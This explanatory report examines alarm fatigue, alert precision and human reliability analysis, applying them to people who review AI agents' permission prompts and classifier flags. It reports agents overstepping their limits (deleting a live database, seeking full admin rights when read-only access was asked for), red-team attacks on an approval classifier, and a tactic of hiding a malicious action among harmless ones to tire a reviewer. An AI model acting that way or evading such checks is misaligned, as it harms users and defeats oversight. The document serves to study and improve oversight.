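Results from working hospitals are mixed. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient*, found that new default limits and staff training were not enough to reduce alarm fatigue in an intensive care unit. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, researchers observed 60 Iranian nurses before and after a four-hour workshop, and the share of effective interventions rose from 39% to 47%. The workshop taught nurses about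 the equipment and the harm alarms do, so the improvement may have come from better knowledge rather than fewer alarms.

Switching off a whole class of drug warnings is a simpler test. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the five months before and the five months after a Baltimore hospital stopped showing interaction warnings of intermediate severity but kept the severe ones. The override rates in the table cover only orders that triggered a single warning, because a clinician who cancelled an order with several warnings might have been responding to any of them.

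| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drug orders that triggered any warning | 25.6% | 16.0% |
| Interaction warnings overridden | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Duplicate-drug warnings overridden | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| Allergy warnings overridden | 78.6% | 82.1% |

Acceptance of interaction warnings almost doubled, from 2.1% to 3.9%, after intermediate warnings were removed and only severe ones remained. Clinicians may not have changed their behaviour, because the earlier figure includes both kinds. If they had always accepted 3.9% of severe warnings and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate ones would have produced the same increase.

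The warnings the hospital did not change are a better test of whether clinicians had become more attentive. Clinicians overrode duplicate-drug warnings exactly as often as before and allergy warnings slightly more often. The allergy result is less clear, because some allergy warnings that used to appear alongside an intermediate warning now appeared alone and were therefore counted. Still, neither figure suggests that clinicians had become more attentive. One order in six still triggered a warning, so the hospital may not have removed enough of them.

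Knight and colleagues did not measure whether removing the warnings led to harm. Clinicians cancelled 398 orders after a lone interaction warning in the first period and 175 in the second. The removed warnings may therefore have prompted about 200 cancellations in five months. Some might have protected a patient, while others might have been needless or followed by a new order for the same drug.

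A hospital can also keep its warnings and make the serious ones stand out, which is known as tiering. *Pharmacists’ Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* describes a comparison by Paterno and colleagues of two hospitals that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe warnings where the software sorted them by severity, but only 34% where it did not. The hospitals may have differed in other ways, however. The software may also have blocked clinicians from proceeding, in which case the 100% rate would be weak evidence that they paid attention to the warnings.

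Warnings can also become more precise if the software considers more of the patient's circumstances. PSNet gives the example of drugs that can damage the kidneys. If the software checks the patient's kidney tests first, it can warn only about patients at high risk.

### Reducing harm

The best evidence that better-chosen warnings can change treatment comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) tested software that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to it at different times, in random order. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations with the new software, and the true figure was probably between 5% and 18%.

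Only five of the nine units had used interaction warnings before, so the other four gained warnings rather than losing unimportant ones. The 12% therefore combines the effects of removing poor warnings and adding good ones. The trial counted dangerous combinations and did not measure injuries, although fewer dangerous combinations should mean fewer injuries.

A trial in Melbourne directly measured harm when hospitals used fewer alarms. Many wards put pressure-sensitive pads under patients who are likely to fall, and an alarm sounds when the patient gets up. In earlier research, 52% of these alarms were false, and nurses who were not already in the room took an average of 65 seconds to respond, which is long enough for a patient to fall. Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 18 wards to use fewer of these alarms or none (*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms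 to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*).

Before the trial, hospital representatives decided that the alarms would have to prevent at least 2 falls per 1,000 patient-days to justify their costs. The wards started with about 10 falls per 1,000 patient-days, so the representatives were willing to accept up to a fifth more falls without the alarms.

| Alarm use | Estimated change in falls per 1,000 patient-days | Upper plausible limit |
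|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 0.22 more | 2.00 more |
| Eliminated | 0.90 more | 3.68 more |

Reducing the alarms narrowly passed the test but eliminating them did not, although the trial did not show that eliminating them caused more falls. Many wards did not keep to their assigned alarm level, and those assigned to eliminate alarms had done so in only 29 of 45 monthly checks. Patients on those wards reported that alarms disturbed their sleep less.

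Other studies added continuous monitoring to ordinary wards and kept the number of alerts low. In one study listed in *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards*, the system produced about 4 alerts per patient per day, and serious adverse events fell from 0.34% to 0.12%. Another system produced about 3 alerts per patient per day, but serious events hardly changed (58% without it and 56% with it). Monitors in the San Francisco intensive care units sounded 187 times per bed per day. Monitoring can evidently help patients with far fewer alarms than that, but these studies did not compare low alert rates with high ones.

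### Alarms that state how likely a problem is

Most detectors calculate a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. A yes-or-no alarm doesn't show whether the score was barely over the threshold or far above it. A graded alarm, also called a likelihood alarm, does show this, for example with amber for a possible problem and red for a probable one.

In the earlier example, 90 of the 585 flags were true. Suppose the detector marks 100 flags red, 60 of them true, and the other 485 amber, 30 of them true. Precision is then 60% for red flags and about 6% for amber ones, compared with 15% overall. A reviewer with time for only 100 flags could find 60 true ones by opening the red flags, instead of about 15 by opening flags at random.

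This works only if the score indicates how likely a problem is. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, built software that learnt from past heart-surgery cases which drugs and tests doctors usually order for a patient in a given condition. It scored each decision as 1 minus the estimated probability of that decision, so an order that doctors would make in only 2% of similar cases scored 0.98. The software raised an alert only if the decision was still unusual when it reassessed the patient's condition a day later. Experts judged 222 alerts, and the share that were true ranged from 25% to 66%, with the highest share among the strongest outliers, which a yes-or-no alarm would not have distinguished from weaker ones.

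Wiczorek and Manzey's 2014 paper *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* compared graded alarms with yes-or-no alarms in an experiment where participants also had a second task. People with graded alarms trusted the system more, complied with it more often and did better on both tasks. When participants could cross-check alarms, those with yes-or-no alarms did worse on the second task, but those with graded alarms did not.

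People may stop responding to the lowest level of a graded alarm. In the example above, a reviewer with a threshold of 25% would ignore every amber flag and miss 30 bad cases. An organisation that cannot accept those misses needs to give someone the time and a reason to check amber flags.

### Reducing an AI agent's permission prompts

Developers of AI agents can reduce permission prompts by limiting what the agent can do. A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files an agent can change and which internet addresses it can reach. The agent can work freely inside it and has to ask only when it needs to go beyond those limits. Sandboxing reportedly cut permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use.

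A user who used to see 100 prompts a day would then see 16. If one prompt in 1,000 had been dangerous and the sandbox removed only harmless ones, about one in 160 would now be dangerous. That rate is higher than the one in 360 at which reading became worthwhile for the earlier user who could spot only a tenth of dangerous commands.

A sandbox protects only what lies outside it, so its boundaries must be right. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* reports that an agent made by Replit deleted a live database in July 2025 because an overly broad configuration had given it access during development work. No widely used product has a systematic way to narrow an agent's permissions after a user has widened them.

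An agent can ask the user to approve its whole plan before it starts, which replaces many small decisions with one larger one. Users reject plans far more often than individual commands, but an agent often discovers new subtasks as it works. A user who approves a plan to remove old files has not decided whether a particular file is old, and the agent may get that wrong.

A classifier can instead judge each action as it arises. In Anthropic's automatic mode, the classifier lets routine actions through and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval. In one case at Anthropic, the classifier caught an agent trying to grant full administrative control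 when the user had asked it to set up read-only access to billing records.

Attackers can look for gaps in a classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested Anthropic's classifier with artificial attacks, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

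### Real sessions with manual and automatic approval

Anthropic also compared manual and automatic approval in real work from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a company's live database.

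Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic approval. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the pipeline flagged. Suppose the manual and automatic modes had the same number of sessions, each with 63 seriously harmful ones, and the pipeline flagged all of those. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 automatic ones in total, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally dangerous. This could happen if the pipeline flagged many dangerous attempts that the classifier had already stopped. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

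Users had also chosen their own mode, since automatic approval was not yet the default. Those who chose automatic approval may have been more experienced, had better backups or given the agent safer work, which would make the mode look safer than it was. But they may have used it for long, unattended tasks in which more could go wrong, which would make it look riskier. The grading was also done by a model, which may have overlooked the same kinds of harm as the classifier and so made automatic approval look safer than it was.

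The comparison is still useful evidence that serious, unrequested harm gets past manual approval in real work. But it cannot show that switching a given user to automatic approval would cut their risk by more than half. Anthropic could estimate the effect of switching by randomly assigning the mode to users who agreed to it, then counting harm in all their sessions.

### What a filter removes

The main objection to all these methods is that they remove some true alerts along with the false ones. Knight and colleagues cite a study of warnings about drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm. Restricting the warnings to the drugs most obviously linked to the problem would have identified fewer than half of the patients at risk, and the remaining warnings would have been no more precise. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds that reducing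 alarms is not enough if important signals arrive late or staff have to watch patients more closely to compensate.

The usual reply is that an alert doesn't help if nobody reads it. If a filter removes 80% of the false flags from the stream of 585, but also 10% of the 90 true ones, 180 flags remain, of which 81 are true. A reviewer with time for 120 flags would then find about 54 true ones, up from about 18 without the filter. But a reviewer with time to read all 585 carefully would save time and miss 9 true flags. In general, a filter that removes 10% of true alerts helps only if people's response rate to the remaining true ones rises by more than a ninth, for example from 45% to over 50%.

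This calculation assumes that the filter mainly removes harmless cases. A classifier that blocks dangerous actions instead makes them even rarer among the actions left for people to review. People may add little as a second check on such a classifier. In Anthropic's controlled test, the testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

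Human reviewers might contribute more if they were more attentive. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that people remain necessary because some dangers depend on facts that only the user knows, such as a boundary they never stated. This supports asking people about those ambiguous cases rather than about every routine command.

People may also get worse at recognising problems if a filter handles nearly all of them. None of these trials measured this effect, so its size is unknown. An organisation could give reviewers some practice, and also check the filter, by having them examine a random sample of the alerts it removes. The sample would need to be large. Even if reviewers found no true alerts in a sample of 300, as many as 1% of the removed alerts could plausibly be true.

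## Putting precision, volume and override culture into a reliability estimate

An organisation can't work out how much protection a detector and its reviewers provide together without estimating how often people act on a true flag. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have long made similar estimates, because preventing an accident can depend on an operator responding to an alarm. Their methods, called human reliability analysis, provide much more guidance on the number of alarms than on how many are true.

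### From a task to an error probability

An analyst first divides a task into steps, such as noticing an alarm, working out its cause and closing a valve. The analyst gives each step a starting error probability, then raises or lowers it for performance-shaping factors such as time pressure, training and display design. The analyst then estimates the chance that someone will notice and correct an error in time.

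SPAR-H, a simplified method that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, uses a worksheet to estimate the probability of human error. NRC guidance describes five steps. The analyst decides whether the task involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance-shaping factors, and calculates the adjusted error probability. The analyst then accounts for dependence, where one failure can make another more likely, and checks the result against a minimum value.

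SPAR-H starts with an error probability of 1% for diagnosis and 0.1% for action. Deciding whether a flag is true is diagnosis, so the estimate for a reviewer starts at 1%. A poor display multiplies this by 10 and high stress doubles it, which gives 20% when both apply. None of these numbers comes from tests of people reviewing AI flags.

### Alarms that sound together

An older method, THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), treats alarms in more detail. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, estimated that an operator facing a single alarm during normal running would fail to respond once in 10,000 times. If a second alarm sounds at about the same time, the chance of failing to respond to it is 1 in 1,000. The chance then doubles with each further alarm until it reaches 25% at the tenth, where it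 stays.

An analyst often can't predict which alarm the operator will deal with first, so Swain and Guttmann also averaged the probabilities to give the chance of missing a randomly chosen alarm in the group.

| Alarms sounding together | Chance of missing the last one dealt with | Chance of missing one picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
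| 10 | 25% | 5% |
| 16 to 20 | 25% | 15% |
| More than 40 | 25% | 25% |

By these figures, an operator would miss about one alarm in 20 during episodes of ten alarms. Swain and Guttmann call the values speculative and allow that they could be ten times too high or too low. They chose doubling rather than a steeper rise because several alarms at once should also make an operator more alert. The 25% is the error rate they generally assume under high stress.

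In the table, a group of alarms counts as one if a trained operator would treat them as a single problem. This matters for AI because one incident can produce many flags. The attack on the US supercomputing centre that set off 1,101 alerts would count as one alarm if analysts recognised that the alerts belonged together, and as far more than 40 if they didn't.

Swain and Guttmann define a response as noticing the alarm, acknowledging it, deciding what to do and starting to do it. They leave the analyst to estimate separately whether the decision was right. A reviewer who promptly opens every flag but dismisses half of the true ones would do well on this measure.

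The table also assumes that a horn and a blinking light have just drawn the operator's attention. Once the operator cancels these signals, the alarm is only a steady light among 20 or more others. Swain and Guttmann put the chance of noticing it on a later hourly look at the panel at 5%. Four such looks before the end of a shift would give a 19% chance of noticing it. A flag that a reviewer has glanced at and left in a queue is more like the steady light, so the table's low probabilities would be far too optimistic for it.

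### Where alert precision is missing

Swain and Guttmann list the number of false alarms among the most important influences on how operators respond to alarm panels, but their table does not account for it. The table assigns ten alarms the same error probabilities whether nine of them are usually true or usually false. Swain and Guttmann say only that a history of frequent false alarms could raise the one-in-10,000 estimate by one or more orders of magnitude. They had no data on this from alarm panels and relied on studies of guard duty.

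Swain and Guttmann give a number for one similar situation, in which technicians calibrating equipment repeatedly set off alarms that the operator expects and can ignore. They had seen operators become annoyed and silence alarms without checking that each one came from the calibration. For a single alarm under these conditions, they raised their estimate of the chance of failure tenfold, to 1 in 1,000.

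We can't assume the same tenfold increase applies to a reviewer of AI flags. Control-room operators typically estimated that 15% to 50% of their alarms were false, which implies a precision of at least 50%. Many AI detectors have far lower precision, and the handbook gives no basis for choosing between multipliers of 10, 100 and 1,000 when nine flags in ten are false.

SPAR-H has no factor for precision either. Its stress factor covers several alarms sounding unexpectedly at once, which is a matter of volume. An analyst could treat false alarms as a fault in the display, but would then have to choose between "poor", which multiplies the error probability by 10, and "missing or misleading", which multiplies it by 50. That choice would put the estimate for a diagnosis at 10% or 50%.

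*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2022) describes the NRC's newer method. The method has 20 factors, which the NRC groups under environment, system, personnel and task. The table shows where an analyst might put the three conditions that matter most for flags.

| Condition | THERP | SPAR-H | IDHEAS-ECA |
|---|---|---|---|
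| Many alarms | Error probabilities by number of alarms | Stress | Interruption, mental fatigue, time pressure |
| Many false alarms | A rough remark about orders of magnitude | Perhaps the display | Information availability and reliability |
| A habit of dismissing alarms | Administrative control | Work processes | Work processes, teamwork and organisation |

"Information availability and reliability" is the closest of these to precision. But an analyst cannot determine from a rating of how reliable the information is how much worse people respond at a precision of 9% than at 45%.

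IDHEAS-ECA may be the easiest of the three methods to extend, because the NRC has collected the research behind it into 27 data tables, 20 of them on the effects of its factors. Experiments on false alarms could be added to those tables. The NRC has also funded Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to evaluate the technical basis for how the method combines its factors, so that part of the method may change.

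### Three things that must go right

Instead of looking for one multiplier for precision, an analyst can divide the response to a true flag into three parts:

P(acted on) = P(opened) × P(judged correctly, if opened) × P(acted on, if judged correctly)

If reviewers open 90% of true flags, judge 80% of those correctly, and act on 95% of the ones they judge correctly, they act on about 68% of all true flags. Precision, volume and override culture affect these three rates differently.

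| Term | Low precision | High volume | Override culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | People skip flags that are probably false | Reviewers run out of time | Blanket rules hide flags, and colleagues advise ignoring them |
| Judged correctly | People miss rare problems even when looking at them | Each flag gets less time | Reviewers look for a reason to dismiss |
| Acted on | Little direct effect | Other urgent work gets in the way | Escalating brings blame or no reply |

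Research on alarms gives some support to the division between opening and judging. Manzey and colleagues describe two stages. A person first decides whether to obey an alarm, ignore it or look for more information, and then decides what to do with that information. A reviewer can fail at the first stage by ignoring a detector they no longer trust, or at the second by looking at a rare threat without recognising it.

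**Opened.** An organisation can often estimate this term roughly from its own logs, as the share of alerts on which analysts reach any decision. This is 1 minus the "uninvestigated rate" used by Ndichu and colleagues. A survey by the security company Vectra AI found that teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. If those teams chose alerts at random, they would open about a third of the true ones. They would open a larger share if they could tell which alerts were serious before opening them.

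Permission prompts need more care because a user can approve one without reading it, and the log will still record a decision. Users can also stop some prompts from appearing. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a command. An estimate based only on prompts that appeared would omit the dangerous actions that these settings let through.

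Experts can estimate the **judged correctly** term by reviewing overrides, if they also examine flags that reviewers accepted. Ndichu and colleagues suggest tracking how far an analyst's accuracy falls between the start of a shift and a later time. A safety estimate should use accuracy on true flags only, because overall accuracy might rise if a tired analyst dismissed everything.

Experiments can suggest how much a flag's design matters to this term. Manzey and colleagues cite a study by Bustamante in which 18% of alarms were true, and people were better at telling true alarms from false ones when they had a way to check them. Hossain and colleagues tested fuller permission prompts, which also belong under this term because they gave people facts they needed to judge a request.

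The **acted on** term has the least evidence. To estimate it, an organisation would have to track what happened to flags after a reviewer confirmed them. Target's unanswered alarm may have failed at this step, and a sepsis alert would fail here if a nurse promised to notify a doctor but never did. Measures of override culture, such as whether promised follow-ups take place, are most useful for estimating this term.

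The product is exact only if all three terms describe the same reviewers and the same kind of flag. If the first term comes from a security centre and the second from a radiology clinic, the product is a guess, though it may still show which term is weakest. The formula covers only true flags, so harmful responses to false ones need a separate estimate.

### Choosing a threshold

Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are bad and an organisation can choose between two detector settings. Setting A flags almost everything suspicious, while setting B flags only the stronger cases. The base-rate arithmetic gives the following results.

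| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 1% |
| True flags | 95 | 80 |
| False flags | 990 | 99 |
| All flags | 1,085 | 179 |
| Precision | 9% | 45% |

Detector A flags 95 bad cases and B flags 80, but a flagged case is stopped only if a reviewer acts on it. The number stopped is the number of bad cases flagged multiplied by the response rate, which is the share of those flags that reviewers act on. A therefore stops more bad cases than B only if its response rate is more than 80 ÷ 95, or about 84%, of B's. If reviewers act on 90% of true flags under B, they must act on more than about 76% under A.

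Flag volume alone could decide between A and B. Suppose the 10,000 cases arrive every day, each reviewer can handle 120 flags a day, and reviewers open flags in no particular order. Two reviewers could open every flag under B but only 22% of those under A, so they would reach 80 true flags under B and about 21 under A. The organisation would need eight reviewers to reach more true flags under A than under B, and ten to open every flag under A.

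Low precision could also make reviewers worse at judging the flags they open. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool-search experiment, people who could not correct their answers found 90% of tools when half the images contained one, and 81% when one in ten did. Those two rates of tool images are close to the precision of B and A, respectively. The detection rate was a tenth lower when tools were rarer, and an effect of this size would not make B better than A if reviewers opened every flag. But if they left some unopened, the share opened under A would have to be at least 94% of the share opened under B for A to match B, which would take nine reviewers.

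Whether people open flags that are probably false depends heavily on whether they can check them. When students in control-room experiments by Manzey and colleagues had no way to check alarms, they answered about 16% of them at 10% precision and roughly half at 50% precision. If reviewers behaved like that, B would stop far more bad cases. When students could check quickly and had only one other task, they examined most alarms at both levels, which would favour A. Reviewers who have more to lose from a missed case than these students did would probably ignore fewer flags.

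Even if the response rate did not fall, A's extra flags might not be worth answering. Moving from B to A adds 906 flags, of which only 15 are true, a precision of 1.7%. The threshold formula from the theory of alarm responses implies that these flags are worth answering only if the net benefit of catching a bad case is more than about 59 times the loss from answering a false flag. The benefit could easily be that large for a planned shooting but is unlikely to be for a mislabelled invoice.

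An organisation could also show reviewers B's 179 flags first and put the other 906 in a second queue. Anything reviewers caught in the second queue would be a gain, as long as reviewing it did not take time or attention from the first.

### Adjusting for fatigue without passing 100%

In Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers, people caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length. To use this result elsewhere, an analyst has to express the drop as a factor, which can be done in several ways.

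The testers' chance of missing a command rose from 83% to 95%, a relative increase of only 14%. Their odds of a miss rose by a factor of about 3.9, from about 4.9 (83 to 17) to 19 (95 to 5).

An analyst who multiplied the 83% by 3.9 would get an impossible error probability of 324%. The same problem arises in SPAR-H when conditions are bad. A diagnosis with a poor display (10), extreme stress (5) and high complexity (5) has a combined multiplier of 250, which would turn the starting value of 1% into 250%. When three or more factors make performance worse, SPAR-H uses a correction:

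adjusted error probability = (starting probability × multiplier) ÷ [starting probability × (multiplier − 1) + 1]

For this diagnosis, the correction gives 2.5 ÷ 3.49, or about 72%. The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of its probability. With the testers' starting probability of 83% and a multiplier of 3.9, it reproduces the observed 95%.

The choice of scale matters a lot when an analyst applies the testers' result to better reviewers. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of true flags when fresh.

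| What stays the same as for the testers | Misses when tired |
|---|---|
| The probability of a miss rises by 14% | 11% |
| The odds of a miss rise 3.9-fold | 30% |
| The probability of a catch falls by 71% | 74% |

All three describe the testers equally well, and the test can't show which would hold for a careful reviewer. Odds are practical because they never produce a probability above 100% or below zero, but that doesn't make 30% the right answer. A safety estimate should show how much its conclusion changes under the other two.

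The 3.9 figure may also reflect more than fatigue, since Anthropic did not say whether it placed the dangerous prompts at random. It applies to the whole response rather than to one of the three terms, because a tester who approved a command may not have read it, or may have read it and thought it harmless.

### Two checks that miss the same cases

Many safety arguments rely on two checks, such as a classifier and human review. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the share of dangerous commands that get past both only if the checks fail independently, meaning that a dangerous command the classifier misses is no harder for people to catch than any other. In that case, if the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and people miss 86.4%, 9.5% get past both.

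In Anthropic's test, people caught 13.6% of all dangerous commands but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed, or about 5%. If people's misses had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The gap is probably because some commands look harmless to both people and the classifier.

The difference between 6 and 16 hardly changes the total, because people caught so few commands. It would matter far more if the organisation relied on good reviewers. THERP has five levels of dependence, from none to complete. At the "high" level, once the first check has failed, the chance that the second also fails is halfway between the second check's usual failure rate and 100%. For the testers, this gives 93%, compared with an observed 95%.

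Suppose that the classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands and a careful reviewer misses 10%. If the checks are independent, about 1.1% of dangerous commands get past both. If they are highly dependent, so that the reviewer misses 55% of the commands the classifier missed, about 6% get past both. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would then understate this share by more than a factor of five.

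The testers did not see the classifier's decisions, so the overlap in the test came from the commands themselves. In real use, reviewers could look at an action less carefully if they knew a classifier had already approved it, which would add a second source of dependence. The NRC describes a dependence model for its newer methods that covers this kind of effect by identifying how a first failure changes the conditions for later actions.

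Adding more people has similar limits. Swain and Guttmann estimated that if one of two operators watching the same panel failed to respond to an alarm, the other would fail about 15% of the time, instead of once in 10,000. They also assumed that both would be watching only half the time. Under these assumptions, a second operator reduces the chance of a missed alarm by less than half. They advised analysts to count no more than two operators, even if more were on duty. The 15 people who received the alert about the boy at Kenwood were not 15 independent checks.

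### Measuring the response with planted flags

An organisation can measure its reviewers' response rate directly by planting test flags, which look like ordinary flags but have a known correct answer. The prompt that Anthropic changed partway through each session was one such flag. True flags are often too rare to measure, and planted flags solve this problem. They also cover all three terms if the organisation follows each flag until someone acts on it.

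The number needed depends on how precise the estimate has to be. If the true response rate is about 90%, the number of flags needed to estimate it to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is:

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 138

An estimate to within 2 points would need about 860 planted flags. Both figures assume that responses are independent, which they are not if a few reviewers answer all the flags. In a team of five where one person ignores everything and the others miss nothing, the response rate to 138 planted flags would be about 80%. That rate would describe the team's current output well, but it would not describe any one member or predict what would happen if someone left.

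Planting flags also raises the precision reviewers experience. If an organisation using setting A planted all 138 in one day, precision would rise from 9% to 19%. Reviewers might then open more flags and recognise more threats than usual, so the test would overstate their normal performance. Spreading the flags over 20 working days would add about seven a day and leave precision at just over 9%.

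This is harder when true flags are very rare. In a stream with 9 true flags and about 500 false ones a day, adding seven planted flags a day would raise precision from about 2% to 3%. If a user sees 100 permission prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous, planting one a day would make dangerous prompts 11 times as common. Planting one a week would still more than double their number, and planting 138 would take over two and a half years. A company would have to combine results from many users, as Anthropic did, which would show the average but not which users were careful.

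Some organisations may want planted flags to change how reviewers behave. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose a system for submarines that hides low-value security alerts when the crew is busy. The system would regularly make operators review a sample of cases, so that they don't get used to approving whatever the software decides. They have not tested the idea with people. If it works, the response rate measured with planted flags will hold only while the planting continues.

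The planted flags must also resemble the true flags that matter. Flags copied from past catches are of kinds reviewers have already recognised, so a team that scores 90% on them could do much worse on a new type of attack. Reviewers may also learn to spot planted flags, for example if every one involves a customer account with no history.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers tire as flags accumulate, sending them more flags could make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this for a guard, a program that scores an AI agent's proposed actions for risk and either allows them or passes them to a person. The model assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching one falls by 2 percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%:

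reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would catch a dangerous action 60% of the time at the 45th review and 20% of the time from the 65th onwards. The simulation applied this rule to 125 actions and varied the share that the guard passed to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the person reviews everything |
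|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At each capacity, reviewing about two thirds to three quarters of the actions was safer than reviewing all of them. The guard allowed dangerous actions itself when it sent the reviewer too few, but sending too many meant the reviewer was worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrived.

The guard's scores were real measurements, although one person decided which actions counted as dangerous. The guard was a language model that scored the actions simple rules could not settle, and it was weak. To avoid allowing any dangerous action, it had to flag nearly every safe one for human review. The agreement score of 0.52 mentioned earlier came from three reviewers simulated by a language model, which was told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict. It is therefore not evidence of how much human users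 disagree.

The reviewer's decline was an assumption, and no person took part. The paper acknowledges that its result follows directly from that assumption and describes the result as a reason to run a human study. The mix of actions in the model also matters. Two thirds of the 125 actions were dangerous or needed approval, whereas an agent doing routine work might propose one such action in hundreds. Its reviewer would then have to check many more harmless requests for each dangerous one, and could be overloaded sooner.

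The model doesn't account for precision. It assumes that fifty true flags tire the reviewer as much as fifty false ones, and that the reviewer never comes to trust the guard less. It also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect. Anthropic's testers were at 17% early in a session, already below the model's worst case of 20%, so the model would not fit people like them.

In the same model, an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. A guard that flags 88% of routine actions would send a reviewer about 44 of the first 50. A reviewer who can handle 25 before tiring would then miss the malicious action about 40% of the time. A guard that flags only 26% would send 13, too few to tire the reviewer. Against this second guard, the attacker would need about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer began to tire, but with 250 could still reach the model's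 maximum success rate of 80%.

Researchers could measure the decline instead of assuming it if they planted flags at random points in each session. If they also varied the share of true flags between groups, they could separately measure how much reviewers respond to the number of flags and to their precision.
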